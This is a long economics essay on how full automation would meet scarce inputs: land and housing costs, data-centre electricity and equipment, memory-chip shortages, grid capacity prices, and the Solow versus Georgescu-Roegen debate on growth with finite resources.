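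The cost also looks much better than for indoor wheat. At 4 cents per kWh, the electricity for a kilogram of bacterial protein would cost $0.80. Soybean meal, the main protein feed for livestock, sells for roughly $0.35 to $0.40 a kilogram but contains less protein. After adjustment for protein content, bacterial protein could compete as animal feed if electricity cost about 2.5 cents per kWh and other costs were close to zero. It could compete with more expensive human foods sooner. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory in 2024 that can make 160 tonnes of bacterial protein a year, which is tiny compared with world soybean production.

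People get most of their calories from carbohydrates, which Ritchie considers the hardest part of the diet to produce indoors. Chinese researchers reported in 2021 that they had used enzymes to make starch from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, but only on a laboratory scale. Unless such a process becomes cheap, electricity will replace the land under soybeans more easily than the land under wheat.

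## Housing and the price of land

A house takes up less land than the crops that feed its occupants, but it has to be near the people and places they want to reach. Builders can use somewhat less of that land per home by adding storeys or shrinking gardens. Full automation would make building cheaper everywhere, but buyers who pay mainly for the site would benefit much less.

### A house for the price of renting robots

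In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) imagined robots using solar power to build a house on land the buyer already owns, from materials they mine and refine on site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and robots made by other robots would be cheap to rent.

Each of these conditions removes a cost that most buyers face. Few people own a spare plot where they want to live. Plots might supply clay, sand and timber, but hardly any contain copper for the wiring or ore for steel, and the solar panels would also have to come from elsewhere. The example also leaves out permits, interest, and connections to roads, water and sewers. Later in the essay, Altman calls land "one of the few truly finite assets", expects its value to rise faster than in the past, and proposes taxing it at 2.5% a year.

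Robots already do a small part of home building. The company AUAR puts a robotic arm in a shipping container, where it cuts and nails the timber panels for a typical house in about a day. According to a CNN story quoted on Slashdot's *Could Home-Building Robots Help Fix the Housing Crisis?*, this is 30% cheaper than a normal framing crew. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), a survey of 41 American builders, found that framing made up 16.6% of construction costs and that construction made up 64.4% of the price of a new house. A 30% saving on framing would therefore cut the price by about 3%. Plumbing, wiring, heating and interior finishes together cost over twice as much as framing and involve many different trades.

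### Los Angeles and San Antonio

Around 2019, land made up 60.9% of home values in Los Angeles and roughly 20% in San Antonio, according to Redfin. The median home sold for $625,000 in Los Angeles and roughly $225,000 in San Antonio. The table divides the value of each building using the earlier rough estimate for construction: 35% labour, 30% materials, and 35% other costs such as services, interest, fees and profit.

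| | Los Angeles | San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Site | $380,000 | $45,000 |
| Building labour | $86,000 | $63,000 |
| Materials | $73,000 | $54,000 |
| Other costs | $86,000 | $63,000 |
| **Price** | **$625,000** | **$225,000** |
| Price with free building labour | $539,000 (−14%) | $162,000 (−28%) |
| Price with materials at half cost as well | $503,000 (−20%) | $135,000 (−40%) |
| Price if the whole building were free | $380,000 (−39%) | $45,000 (−80%) |

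The labour share is the least reliable figure here. Vernon estimates in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that a house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work to build. At $45 an hour including benefits, that work would cost $68,000 to $225,000, or 16% to 53% of what Lynch's builders spent on construction.

New homes would probably fall in price by a larger percentage than the table suggests. The land shares describe existing homes, whose buildings have lost value with age. Builders also put up many new homes at the edge of cities, where land is cheap. In Lynch's survey the finished lot made up 13.7% of the price of a new house, while the Texas Real Estate Research Center put land at 33.5% of the cost of American single-family homes in 2016.

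### More building on less land

Substitution between land and buildings is hard to measure because a house's price combines the value of its size and quality with the value of its location. *The Production Function for Housing* (Combes, Duranton and Gobillon, 2021) uses French records of plots that people bought to build single-family houses on, including the size and price of each plot and the cost of the building. The method assumes that builders compete until the price of a plot equals the value of the finished house minus the cost of building it. Under that assumption, the building's share of total cost shows how much more housing each extra euro of construction produces.

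Combes and colleagues found that, on a plot of a given size, spending 10% more on the building produced about 6.5% more housing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between land and building at 0.90 or 1.03, depending on how they accounted for differences between plots. Most earlier estimates lie between 0.50 and 0.75, but many of them rely on land prices inferred from house values, which can bias the result.

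If σ is about 1 and land doubles in price relative to construction, builders use half as much land for each unit of building. American builders have moved in this direction. *Median Lot Prices Reach Record Highs in Several U.S. Regions* (National Association of Home Builders, 2026) reports that 65% of new homes in 2024 stood on less than a fifth of an acre, up from 48% in 2005.

The French estimate covers houses. In a tower, each added floor tends to cost more than the one below it, because a taller building needs deeper foundations, thicker columns, more bracing against wind and more lifts. The lift shafts also take space from every floor they pass through. Robots would make all of this cheaper to build, but the shafts would still take up floor space.

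### Who gets the saving

Suppose each floor of flats in a tower sells for $2 million, and the nth floor costs $1 million plus n × $50,000 to build. A developer stops at the 20th floor, which costs as much to build as it sells for. The flats sell for $40 million in total and cost $30.5 million to build, so competing developers will bid the site up to $9.5 million. Automation then halves the cost of building every floor.

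| | Floors | Building cost | Value of flats | Site price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | $30.5m | $40m | $9.5m |
| Costs halve, flats keep their price | 60 | $75.75m | $120m | $44.25m |
| The same, with a 20-floor limit | 20 | $15.25m | $40m | $24.75m |
| Costs halve, flats halve in price | 20 | $15.25m | $20m | $4.75m |

If only one site can use the new methods, the price of flats stays the same and the landowner becomes nearly five times richer. If every developer uses them, the extra flats push prices down and buyers gain. A citywide height limit stops developers from building the extra flats, so the landowners keep the whole saving, much like the owners of the wheat land in the first section.

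In general, when the supply of land is fixed, cheaper construction raises site prices if the elasticity of demand for housing is greater than σ. This elasticity is the percentage increase in the amount of housing people buy when its price falls by one percent. Demand is very elastic in a single city, because lower prices attract people from elsewhere. It is much less elastic in a whole country, where cheaper construction on its own might lower site prices slightly.

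Higher incomes would push site prices up in either case. Suppose households always spend the same share of their income on housing, and σ is 1, so that landowners always receive 35% of that spending. If incomes double, site prices double too. If construction costs also fall by 80%, people get about 4.5 times as much housing, in size and quality combined, from the same land and pay 55% less per unit.

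### Space, location and permission

The United States has plenty of space for houses. Quarter-acre plots for 140 million homes would cover about 2% of the country outside Alaska and Hawaii. But space is short in some regions. According to ResiClub, builders in the Northeast lack large tracts to develop, so they tear down old houses or build in the gaps between existing ones, while Dallas and Phoenix still have plenty of open land.

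Land prices vary far more by location than building costs do. Davis, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP Codes, and Census Tracts*, estimated land values from 6.7 million appraisals by subtracting the cost of rebuilding each house, reduced for wear, from the house's value. Land at the centre of metropolitan areas with over 2 million houses cost more than 25 times as much as land at the centre of those with fewer than 500,000. *Paying for Dirt*, a comparison of American cities using 2016 data, finds that materials cost about the same everywhere, and that even with differences in wages, construction costs vary far less than home values.

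Planning rules are a third source of scarcity. The economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko tried to isolate their effect by comparing what buyers pay for a slightly larger garden with the average price of land that comes with permission for a house. In Los Angeles and San Francisco around 2000, the extra garden land was worth only about a tenth as much per square metre, which suggests that most of a plot's value lay in the permission. Ross Kendall and Peter Tulip of Australia's central bank used a similar method for Sydney in 2016. They estimated that zoning raised the price of detached houses 73% above the cost of the building and the land, or about 42% of the total price.

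These figures are probably too high, because a strip of garden too small to build on would be worth less per square metre than a full plot even without planning rules. The effects of location and planning are also hard to separate. A ban on flats costs nothing in a shrinking town but a great deal in central Sydney. NAHB reports that median lot prices are highest in New England and on the Pacific coast, at over $150,000, and that these regions are known for restrictive zoning. But many people would pay a lot to live there under any rules. In France, Combes and colleagues found that regulation strongly limits where people can build but has little effect on what kind of house they build once they have permission.

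Rules also make the building itself more expensive. *The High Cost of Producing Multifamily Housing in California* (Ward and Schlake, 2025) compared over 100 completed apartment projects in California, Colorado and Texas. Privately financed apartments in California cost 2.3 times as much per square foot as those in Texas. Land was over three times as expensive in California, according to RAND's *Why Is It So Expensive to Build Affordable Homes in California?* (2025), but construction and other costs were also much higher. City development fees averaged $29,000 per apartment in California and less than $1,000 in Texas.

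Californian projects also took 22 months longer, and 15 of those months passed before construction began. Robots could shorten the building work but not the wait for a permit. Holding a $100,000 site for an extra 22 months costs about $13,000 at 7% interest, and would cost $62,000 at the 30% that a robot boom might bring. Texan law gives local governments 30 days to decide on a proposal, and Ward and Schlake recommend that California copy it. They estimate that closing half of the cost gap with Texas would cut Californian costs by about 28% and could lower rents in new apartments by roughly 15%. Tenants would therefore get a substantial part of the saving, but not all.

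### Housing and the rise in capital's share

Land prices have already changed how rich countries divide their income. For the seven largest advanced economies from 1948 to 2010, Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, measured the share of income that went to owners of capital, including land, after subtracting the wear on buildings and machines. Housing's part rose from about 3% of income to 9%, while the part from all other private business fell from 23% to 20%. Housing therefore accounts for the whole long-run increase.

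Some economists had explained capital's rising share of income by accumulation, arguing that people saved more, owned more capital and so earned more from it. For the whole economy, this explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) above 1, measured net of depreciation, which Rognlie considers unlikely. He partly attributes the rise to scarcity instead. Building became more expensive and land scarcer, and because people do not cut back much when housing costs more, rents rose more than enough to offset the smaller quantity of housing.

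Later work mostly supports him. Gianni La Cava found that the increase in the United States was concentrated in states where it is hard to add housing, though he also attributed much of it to falling interest rates. Much of the income was rent that national accounts assume homeowners pay themselves, so it did not all go to landlords. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton found in 2020 that, excluding housing, labour's share has been fairly stable in most advanced economies but has fallen in the United States. If expensive construction caused part of the increase, full automation would reverse that part, but growing incomes would keep raising the price of land.

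### Making distant land a substitute

Remote work and self-driving cars could reduce the premium people pay for central land. Suppose a commuter values time at $20 an hour and works 230 days a year. Living half an hour closer to work saves an hour a day, worth $4,600 a year, which at 5% interest justifies paying $92,000 more for a site. If a self-driving car lets the commuter sleep or read, and this halves the burden of the journey, the premium falls to $46,000. If the commuter instead works from home three days a week, it falls to about $37,000. Doubling the distance people will travel also quadruples the area within reach of the centre, though the extra cars would need road space.

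The pandemic partly tested this idea. Homes in the centres of large American cities lost value relative to the suburbs, as expected. But national prices rose 24% between late 2019 and late 2021, and John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland attributed over half of that increase to remote work, which led people to want more space at home. Remote work therefore both moved demand outward and increased it. Builders had little time to respond in those two years, and robots might have added homes faster where the rules allowed it.

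Full automation would end commuting to jobs. Sites near offices would lose much of their advantage, but people would still want to live near friends, good restaurants or the sea. Altman attributes the value of land partly to the restaurants, transport and nature around it. Robots could build new towns that offer most of these things and compete with existing cities. These towns might fill slowly, however, because the first residents would have few neighbours to meet.

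## Data centres and the cost of automated thinking

Robots that build towns and software that does office work both need computing power, which comes from data centres full of specialised chips. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman predicted that as machines take over building data centres, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". A month later he said the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", according to Fortune (2025). The phrase "too cheap to meter" dates from 1954, when the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission used it to predict the price of electricity.

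### The cost of running a server

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives figures for a server with eight AI chips. The hardware costs about $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and network brings the total to about $425,000. Spread over five years, that is $85,000 a year. The server draws about 12 kilowatts, so running it non-stop for a year takes 105,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which cost about $8,400 at 8 cents each. Electricity is therefore 9% of the combined yearly cost.

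Estimates from 2026 for whole data centres are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, modelled a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, expects installing a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems to cost $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

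| | Eight-chip server | Epoch AI, 1 gigawatt | Foxconn, 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kWh | 8 cents | 8.3 cents | about 15 cents |
| Electricity per year | $8,400 | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Other costs per year | $85,000 | $7.9 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Electricity's cost share | 9% | 7% | 14% |

Epoch AI's share is lower partly because it counts interest on the investment and assumes the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average. Foxconn's is higher mainly because its power bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kWh. At 8 cents, Foxconn's share would be about 8%.

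Automated thinking could be very cheap, with electricity a small part of its cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an estimate of the brain's computing power that implies one server could replace over a hundred workers, at a cost of about $700 per worker each year, including $65 for electricity. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, so the $700 could be far off, but the split between equipment and electricity would stay the same.

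### What would make electricity the main cost

The server's price would have to fall from $425,000 to about $42,000 for electricity to make up half the cost. It would have to fall below $5,000 for electricity to make up 90%, which is closer to what Altman describes.

Some of that fall could come from lower profits. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has recently kept around three-quarters of its revenue after paying for production. If competition and automation cut the price of the hardware to a quarter and halved the cost of everything around it, the server would cost about $144,000, and electricity would still be only 23% of the total.

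High interest rates would work against Altman's prediction. At a rate of 30%, which a robot boom might bring, the $425,000 server would have to earn about $174,000 a year, and electricity's share would fall below 5%. The share also depends on how long the chips last. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of its data centre at $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, so electricity's share would be about 4.5% in the first case and 8.5% in the second. Rapid progress in chip design keeps the share low because it leads companies to replace chips that still work.

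Automation would also make electricity cheaper. If solar farms and servers both became ten times cheaper, electricity would still be 9% of the cost of computing. Altman's prediction therefore requires chips to become cheaper much faster than power stations. Today's costs are a long way from this, but it seems plausible in the long run, since a chip contains very little material and a power station contains a lot of steel and copper.

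### Why a small cost holds up construction

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by data centres built for AI rose by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world electricity demand. Growth is much more concentrated geographically, and in 2025 the IEA expected data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030.

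Data centres can afford expensive power. If the price tripled to 25 cents per kWh, the yearly cost of Epoch AI's data centre would rise by only 14%. A smelter would close at that price, which is why data centres have been able to take over smelter sites. Developers are short of time more than money, because a year's delay after the equipment has arrived wastes most of $7.9 billion, a sum about 13 times the yearly power bill.

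The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of their power equipment takes longer to get. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's findings, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are reluctant to build many new factories in case demand falls again. A site that draws a gigawatt may also need new transmission lines, which require permits along the whole route. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

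These limits seem to constrain data centres even as spending on them rises. Five technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and the IEA expected their investment to rise by 75% in 2026. Yet its central forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 is close to its forecast from a year earlier, because shortages of equipment and grid connections have made faster growth less likely.

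### Effects on other users' bills

A new data centre can make electricity cheaper or more expensive for other customers on its grid. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 TWh, so they pay a grid charge of 10 cents per kWh. A data centre that uses another 2 TWh on the existing lines lowers the charge to 8.3 cents. If it needs new lines and power stations that cost $300 million a year, and all customers share the bill, the charge rises to 10.8 cents.

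Until recently, American data seemed closer to the first case. States where demand grew more tended to have lower average prices, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres, such as Virginia, often rose less than the national average.

By contrast, factories on the PJM grid, which covers 13 states from New Jersey to northern Illinois, have faced higher capacity charges. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price in auctions based on forecasts of demand. This capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024 to $329.17 in 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI data centres are driving up power bills*. At Belden Brick, an Ohio brickmaker, the monthly capacity charge rose from $1,600 to $12,000,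 and electricity costs rose by 90% in a year.

The new capacity price comes to about 1.4 cents per kWh for a factory that runs day and night, up from 0.1 cents. A factory with the same peak demand that works 40 hours a week pays nearly 6 cents per kWh, because it spreads the charge over fewer kilowatt-hours. Capacity alone would take a third of the electricity budget of an aluminium smelter that can afford only $40 per megawatt-hour. Existing power stations also receive the higher price, and much of what they receive is economic rent.

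Constantin attributes the rise in the capacity price mainly to data centres. Wholesale electricity prices in the region also rose, by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but an independent market monitor attributed at most a quarter of that rise to data centres. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts instead. They point out that prices rose far less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts. Both explanations could be partly right, since forecasts of data-centre demand can raise capacity prices years before anyone uses the power.

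### From quartz to memory chips

Chips are made from quartz, which is plentiful. A blank silicon wafer 30 centimetres across costs roughly $100, and the same wafer covered with the most advanced circuits sells for around $20,000. Nearly all of the difference pays for machinery, skilled work, energy and profit. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and it ships only a few dozen a year. Chip factories also need helium, and the grids that supply data centres need copper. The IEA warns that the power equipment in data centres depends partly on materials from a few producers, notably China.

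In 2026, memory was the scarcest part. An AI chip has to read huge amounts of data for every word it produces, so manufacturers shorten the path by stacking chips of DRAM, the memory that holds the data a processor is working on, beside the processor. This high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches wafers to it loses about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for every gigabyte it gains.

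Long-term supply agreements and existing AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to a December 2026 forecast by the market research company IDC, summarised in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). The table combines figures from that article and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 and the PC figure for 2025 are calculated from IDC's percentages.

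| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | no figure | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

On these figures, people will spend about 12% more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and get 25% fewer of them. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments in that quarter were already 22% lower than a year earlier, a record fall. The forecasts are less certain. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a larger fall for the year than IDC now expects, but IDC has since cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

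Higher memory costs affect cheap phones most. If the memory in a phone costs $40 more, a $150 phone becomes 27% more expensive and a $1,000 phone only 4%. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and shipments of Android phones, which include nearly all cheap phones, to fall by 15.8%.

The rise in the average price overstates how much individual phones have gone up. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes. If phones under $200 averaged $130 in 2025, the others averaged about $690. With those prices unchanged, the new mix alone would raise the overall average to about $584, which would account for more than half of the expected increase. But some of the missing cheap phones are probably still on sale, now priced at $220, so the true effect of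 the mix is smaller. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30%.

Phone makers have few substitutes for memory. They can put less of it in each phone, but software needs a certain amount. *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang, 2026) says Apple and Samsung were reportedly considering Chinese suppliers. Samsung is one of the largest memory makers, but it can presumably earn more by selling its chips to AI companies. When phone makers build fewer phones, they also need fewer processors, and shipments of both fell, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026).

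Unlike land, memory is scarce only until companies build more factories. IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, partly because new capacity will go to AI and servers first, while some in the industry expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. AI companies are short of memory too, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Robots might build memory factories faster, but if an automated economy doubled its computing power every year, memory production would have to grow about as fast.

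### Getting around the grid

Data-centre developers who cannot get a grid connection can generate their own power. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by using gas turbines, though nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby parts of Memphis rose sharply afterwards. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports that American developers plan 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power, but that construction or land clearing has started on only about a fifth of the projects. Developers must compete with other buyers for scarce turbines. On-site plants also need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, because they have no grid backup if a turbine fails, and because the load can swing by half within a second. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

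Developers who build elsewhere do so mostly to get power sooner. Cheaper power is a weaker reason, since halving the electricity price would save only about 3.5% of total costs in Epoch AI's model. IFP, an American think tank, mentions a five-gigawatt campus that a US-owned company proposed in Brazil to meet demand that American grids could not. Cheaper construction is also a weak reason to move. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre at $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The $1.6 billion saving is small compared with the cost of the chips, and export controls keep the best chips out of China. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

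Running data centres when power is plentiful works well on a small scale. Grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. In Epoch AI's model, idling that much would cost about $21 million a year per gigawatt, far less than even a week's delay. The technical difficulty is pausing large computations safely.

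A data centre on solar power alone, without batteries, might run a quarter of the time. Even with free electricity, each unit of computing would cost about 2.6 times as much as it does now, because the chips would be idle the rest of the time. If chips became as cheap as Altman expects, companies could afford to leave them idle when the sun isn't shining.

### Whether efficiency has reduced electricity use

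The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Most of this must come from better software and smaller models, because chips improve more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since 2024, and its computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt rises by about 40% a year.

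Chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, whereas aluminium smelters use only about twice theirs. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. The eight-chip server uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation, over 100 million times as much. A calculation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, efficiency could in principle improve by a factor of 100,000.

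So far, electricity use has risen even as efficiency has improved. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, they could have run 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The number of users only tripled. Much of the remaining capacity went into harder tasks, such as generating video and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

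The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in 1865, when better steam engines had made coal power cheaper and Britain burned more coal. Total use rises if halving the cost per task more than doubles the number of tasks, and AI use seems to have grown by much more than that. Part of the growth came from models becoming more capable. But most of today's use would be unaffordable at the efficiency of a few years ago, so efficiency gains have probably raised total electricity use.

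AI could also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known applications, such as better control of factories, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. The saving depends on companies overcoming barriers that have kept many of them from using these applications.

Demand for some kinds of computing, such as generating text for people to read, may level off. Kauf calculates that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. An agent that tests software or designs a motor produces work that nobody has to read, so human reading speed does not limit how much electricity such agents could use.

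## Whether growth can continue when one input is limited

AI agents could use more and more electricity for as long as someone supplied it. Economists began seriously studying whether a whole economy could keep growing if the supply of one input did not keep up after Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. It used computer simulations to argue that shrinking resources and growing pollution could make the world economy collapse. Robert Solow, who had devised the standard model of economic growth, wrote that he had been "suckered into reading" it and wanted to know what economic theory had to say. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) traces the dispute that Solow's answer started, which is still unsettled and also affects models of AI and growth.

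### Living off a finite stock

In 1974 Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published models of the problem in the same issue of *The Review of Economic Studies*. The economy in these models produces goods with labour, capital (machines and buildings) and a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, which it cannot replace once used. Solow asked whether people could consume the same amount every year for ever.

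Whether growth can continue with a limited resource depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between that resource and other inputs. Suppose payments for the resource start at a tenth of all income, as in the first section's example. At σ = 2, an economy that lost the resource entirely would still produce 81% as much as before. At σ = 0.5, each unit of output needs at least a tenth of a unit of the resource, so a stock of 100 units can yield at most 1,000 units of output over all future time, and consumption must eventually fall towards zero. At σ = 1, the economy produces nothing without the resource, but output per unit of the resource has no upper limit.

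Solow concentrated on σ = 1 because the answer is obvious when σ is above or below 1. This makes the case interesting but doesn't show that it is realistic. He and Stiglitz also cited early estimates of σ above 1, but Stiglitz conceded that σ might fall as the resource became scarcer. Whether growth can continue in the distant future depends on how easily other inputs can replace the resource when hardly any of it is left, and data from years when it was plentiful are weak evidence about that.

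### Solow's condition

At σ = 1, with a constant workforce, yearly output is

Q = K^α × R^β

K is capital and R is the amount of the resource used in a year. In a competitive market, the exponents α and β are the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and of the resource. As capital grows, the economy can produce the same output with less of the resource:

R = Q^(1/β) × K^(−α/β)

Suppose output is 100 a year, capital starts at 300, and people invest 5 a year and consume 95. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.05, resource use falls with the sixth power of capital. After 60 years capital has doubled and resource use is down to 1/64 of its first level. The total for all future years is

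total use = first year's use × K₀ / [s × (α/β − 1)]

where K₀ is the starting capital and s is yearly investment. Here this comes to 300 / (5 × 5) = 12. A stock that would last only 12 years at the initial rate of use can therefore support the same consumption for ever.

Total resource use is finite only if α is greater than β. If the two were equal, resource use would fall only in proportion to the growth of capital. In the example, the economy would use 144 years' worth of the resource in its first 600 years, and the total would rise without limit. Solow proved that no other investment plan avoids this, so capital's share of income must exceed the resource's share. Today capital's share is roughly a third and the resource's is less than 5%. The investment of 5 in the example equals what the resource's owners earn. John Hartwick showed in 1977 that an economy of this kind keeps its consumption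 constant if it invests all the rent from its exhaustible resource in machines and buildings.

Solow's model assumes that capital never wears out, which is a serious omission. If machines and buildings lost 5% of their value each year, replacing the losses would take 15 units of output a year at the start and 95 after 320 years. People also invest 5 units a year, so by then nothing would be left to consume. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) single out this kind of steady decay as a powerful threat to Solow's result.

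In Stiglitz's model, better technology sustains output instead, so capital does not have to grow. If technology raises the output from given inputs by 1% a year and β is 0.05, resource use can fall by about 20% a year while output stays the same. In general, resource use can fall at the rate of technical progress divided by β, and consumption per person need not fall as long as the population grows more slowly than this rate.

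Dasgupta and Heal asked what people would choose if they cared less about the future than about the present. Without technical progress, such people would run the resource down quickly and let consumption dwindle, even if they could have sustained a constant level.

### Materials and the machines that work on them

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen became known for his work in mainstream economic theory before he turned to thermodynamics. He attacked the models of Solow and Stiglitz in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979), and his former student Herman Daly renewed the attack in 1997. Both men helped found ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the physical world and subject to its laws.

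Their best argument is that materials become part of the product, while labour and equipment only transform them. A cook and an oven turn flour, sugar and eggs into a cake, but only the ingredients end up in it. Daly pointed out that Solow's formula would allow a cake a thousand times bigger to be baked from the same ingredients, just by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. Better equipment can only reduce waste. If a workshop turns 80% of its brass into taps and loses the rest, better machines could let it make at most 25% more taps of the same weight from the same amount of brass. A product cannot weigh more than the materials that went into it, nor can it contain more copper or iron than they did, because chemistry does not turn one element into another.

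This is a limit of the same kind as the thermodynamic minimum for energy, and it means that σ = 1 cannot describe any product with a fixed composition. Full automation makes the problem more obvious. If capital took over labour's share of income, α would rise to about 0.95. Doubling capital would then cut the resource needed for the same output to about 1/500,000 of its original amount, which is implausible for a material such as the steel in a bridge.

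Some of Georgescu-Roegen's other arguments are weaker. He objected that building more machines also uses up resources, but Couix points out that Solow's model already includes this, because its machines come out of output that took resources to make. Georgescu-Roegen also cited the limit Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824 on the share of heat that an engine can turn into motion, and treated it as a cap on technology in general. Carnot's limit does not directly apply to pumping oil out of the ground, however, because pumping does not turn heat into motion.

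Recycling makes a stock of metal last longer but does not make it infinite. If recyclers recover 90% of a metal each time it is thrown away, people can use each tonne ten times on average, and at 99%, 100 times. Georgescu-Roegen believed that matter scatters irreversibly, much as heat does. This is one of his most disputed claims, because people could in principle collect the scattered atoms again with enough energy.

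Georgescu-Roegen also rejected the idea that markets would save enough for later generations. The price of a painting at auction depends on who bids, and people not yet born cannot bid for today's oil. Stiglitz answered that each owner hopes to sell to a later one, so future demand raises today's price. Georgescu-Roegen doubted that anyone looks more than about 30 years ahead. He also thought that discounting the future makes sense for individuals, who may die before they can enjoy their savings, but not for a nation. Giving every future year equal weight raises another problem, however, because a finite stock divided equally among infinitely many years leaves nothing for any of them. He advised minimising future regrets by using fossil fuels slowly enough to leave time to find an alternative.

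### Weight and value

Solow and Stiglitz replied in 1997. In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, Stiglitz (1997) accepted that a pound of aluminium will always contain a pound of aluminium. But he measured output by the value of the services it provides, and a drinks can now does the same job with far less metal. Pocket calculators weighing a few ounces had likewise replaced calculating machines weighing many pounds. He added that machines made of plentiful materials can reduce the waste of scarce ones. He also said that economists use growth models to think about the next 50 to 60 years, even if the equations extend infinitely far into the future.

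Several ecological economists dismissed this time horizon as an after-the-fact excuse. That seems unfair to Stiglitz, whose chapter in Smith had set very long-run problems aside 18 years earlier. But the time horizon is a poor defence of Solow's model, because Solow had asked specifically about consumption that lasts for ever.

Solow himself replied that replacing nonrenewable resources with renewable ones is "the essence of the matter". He thought the entropy law, by which energy always degrades into less useful forms, had no practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law has very practical consequences, for example that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

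The two sides still disagree about whether the value people get from a kilogram of material or a kilowatt-hour of energy can rise without limit. Daly argued that even a service involves using something physical for a length of time. That is true, but he had no way of converting a limit on weight into a limit on value. Robert Ayres, also an ecological economist, denied that there is a finite limit to the services a given material can provide. Couix concludes that neither side has proved its case, which seems right. The physical limit is firm for a tonne of wheat or a kilometre of cable, but how far it constrains the whole economy depends a lot on whether people want more goods like these or better software as they get richer.

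Solow moved some way towards his critics in 2009. He wrote that it was more realistic to think about switching to a "backstop" technology, such as solar power, than about making a finite stock last for ever. An economy that runs on sunlight and recycled metal does not have to decline, but it could still stop growing, because sunlight arrives at a fixed rate and land has a fixed area.

### How the United States has saved energy

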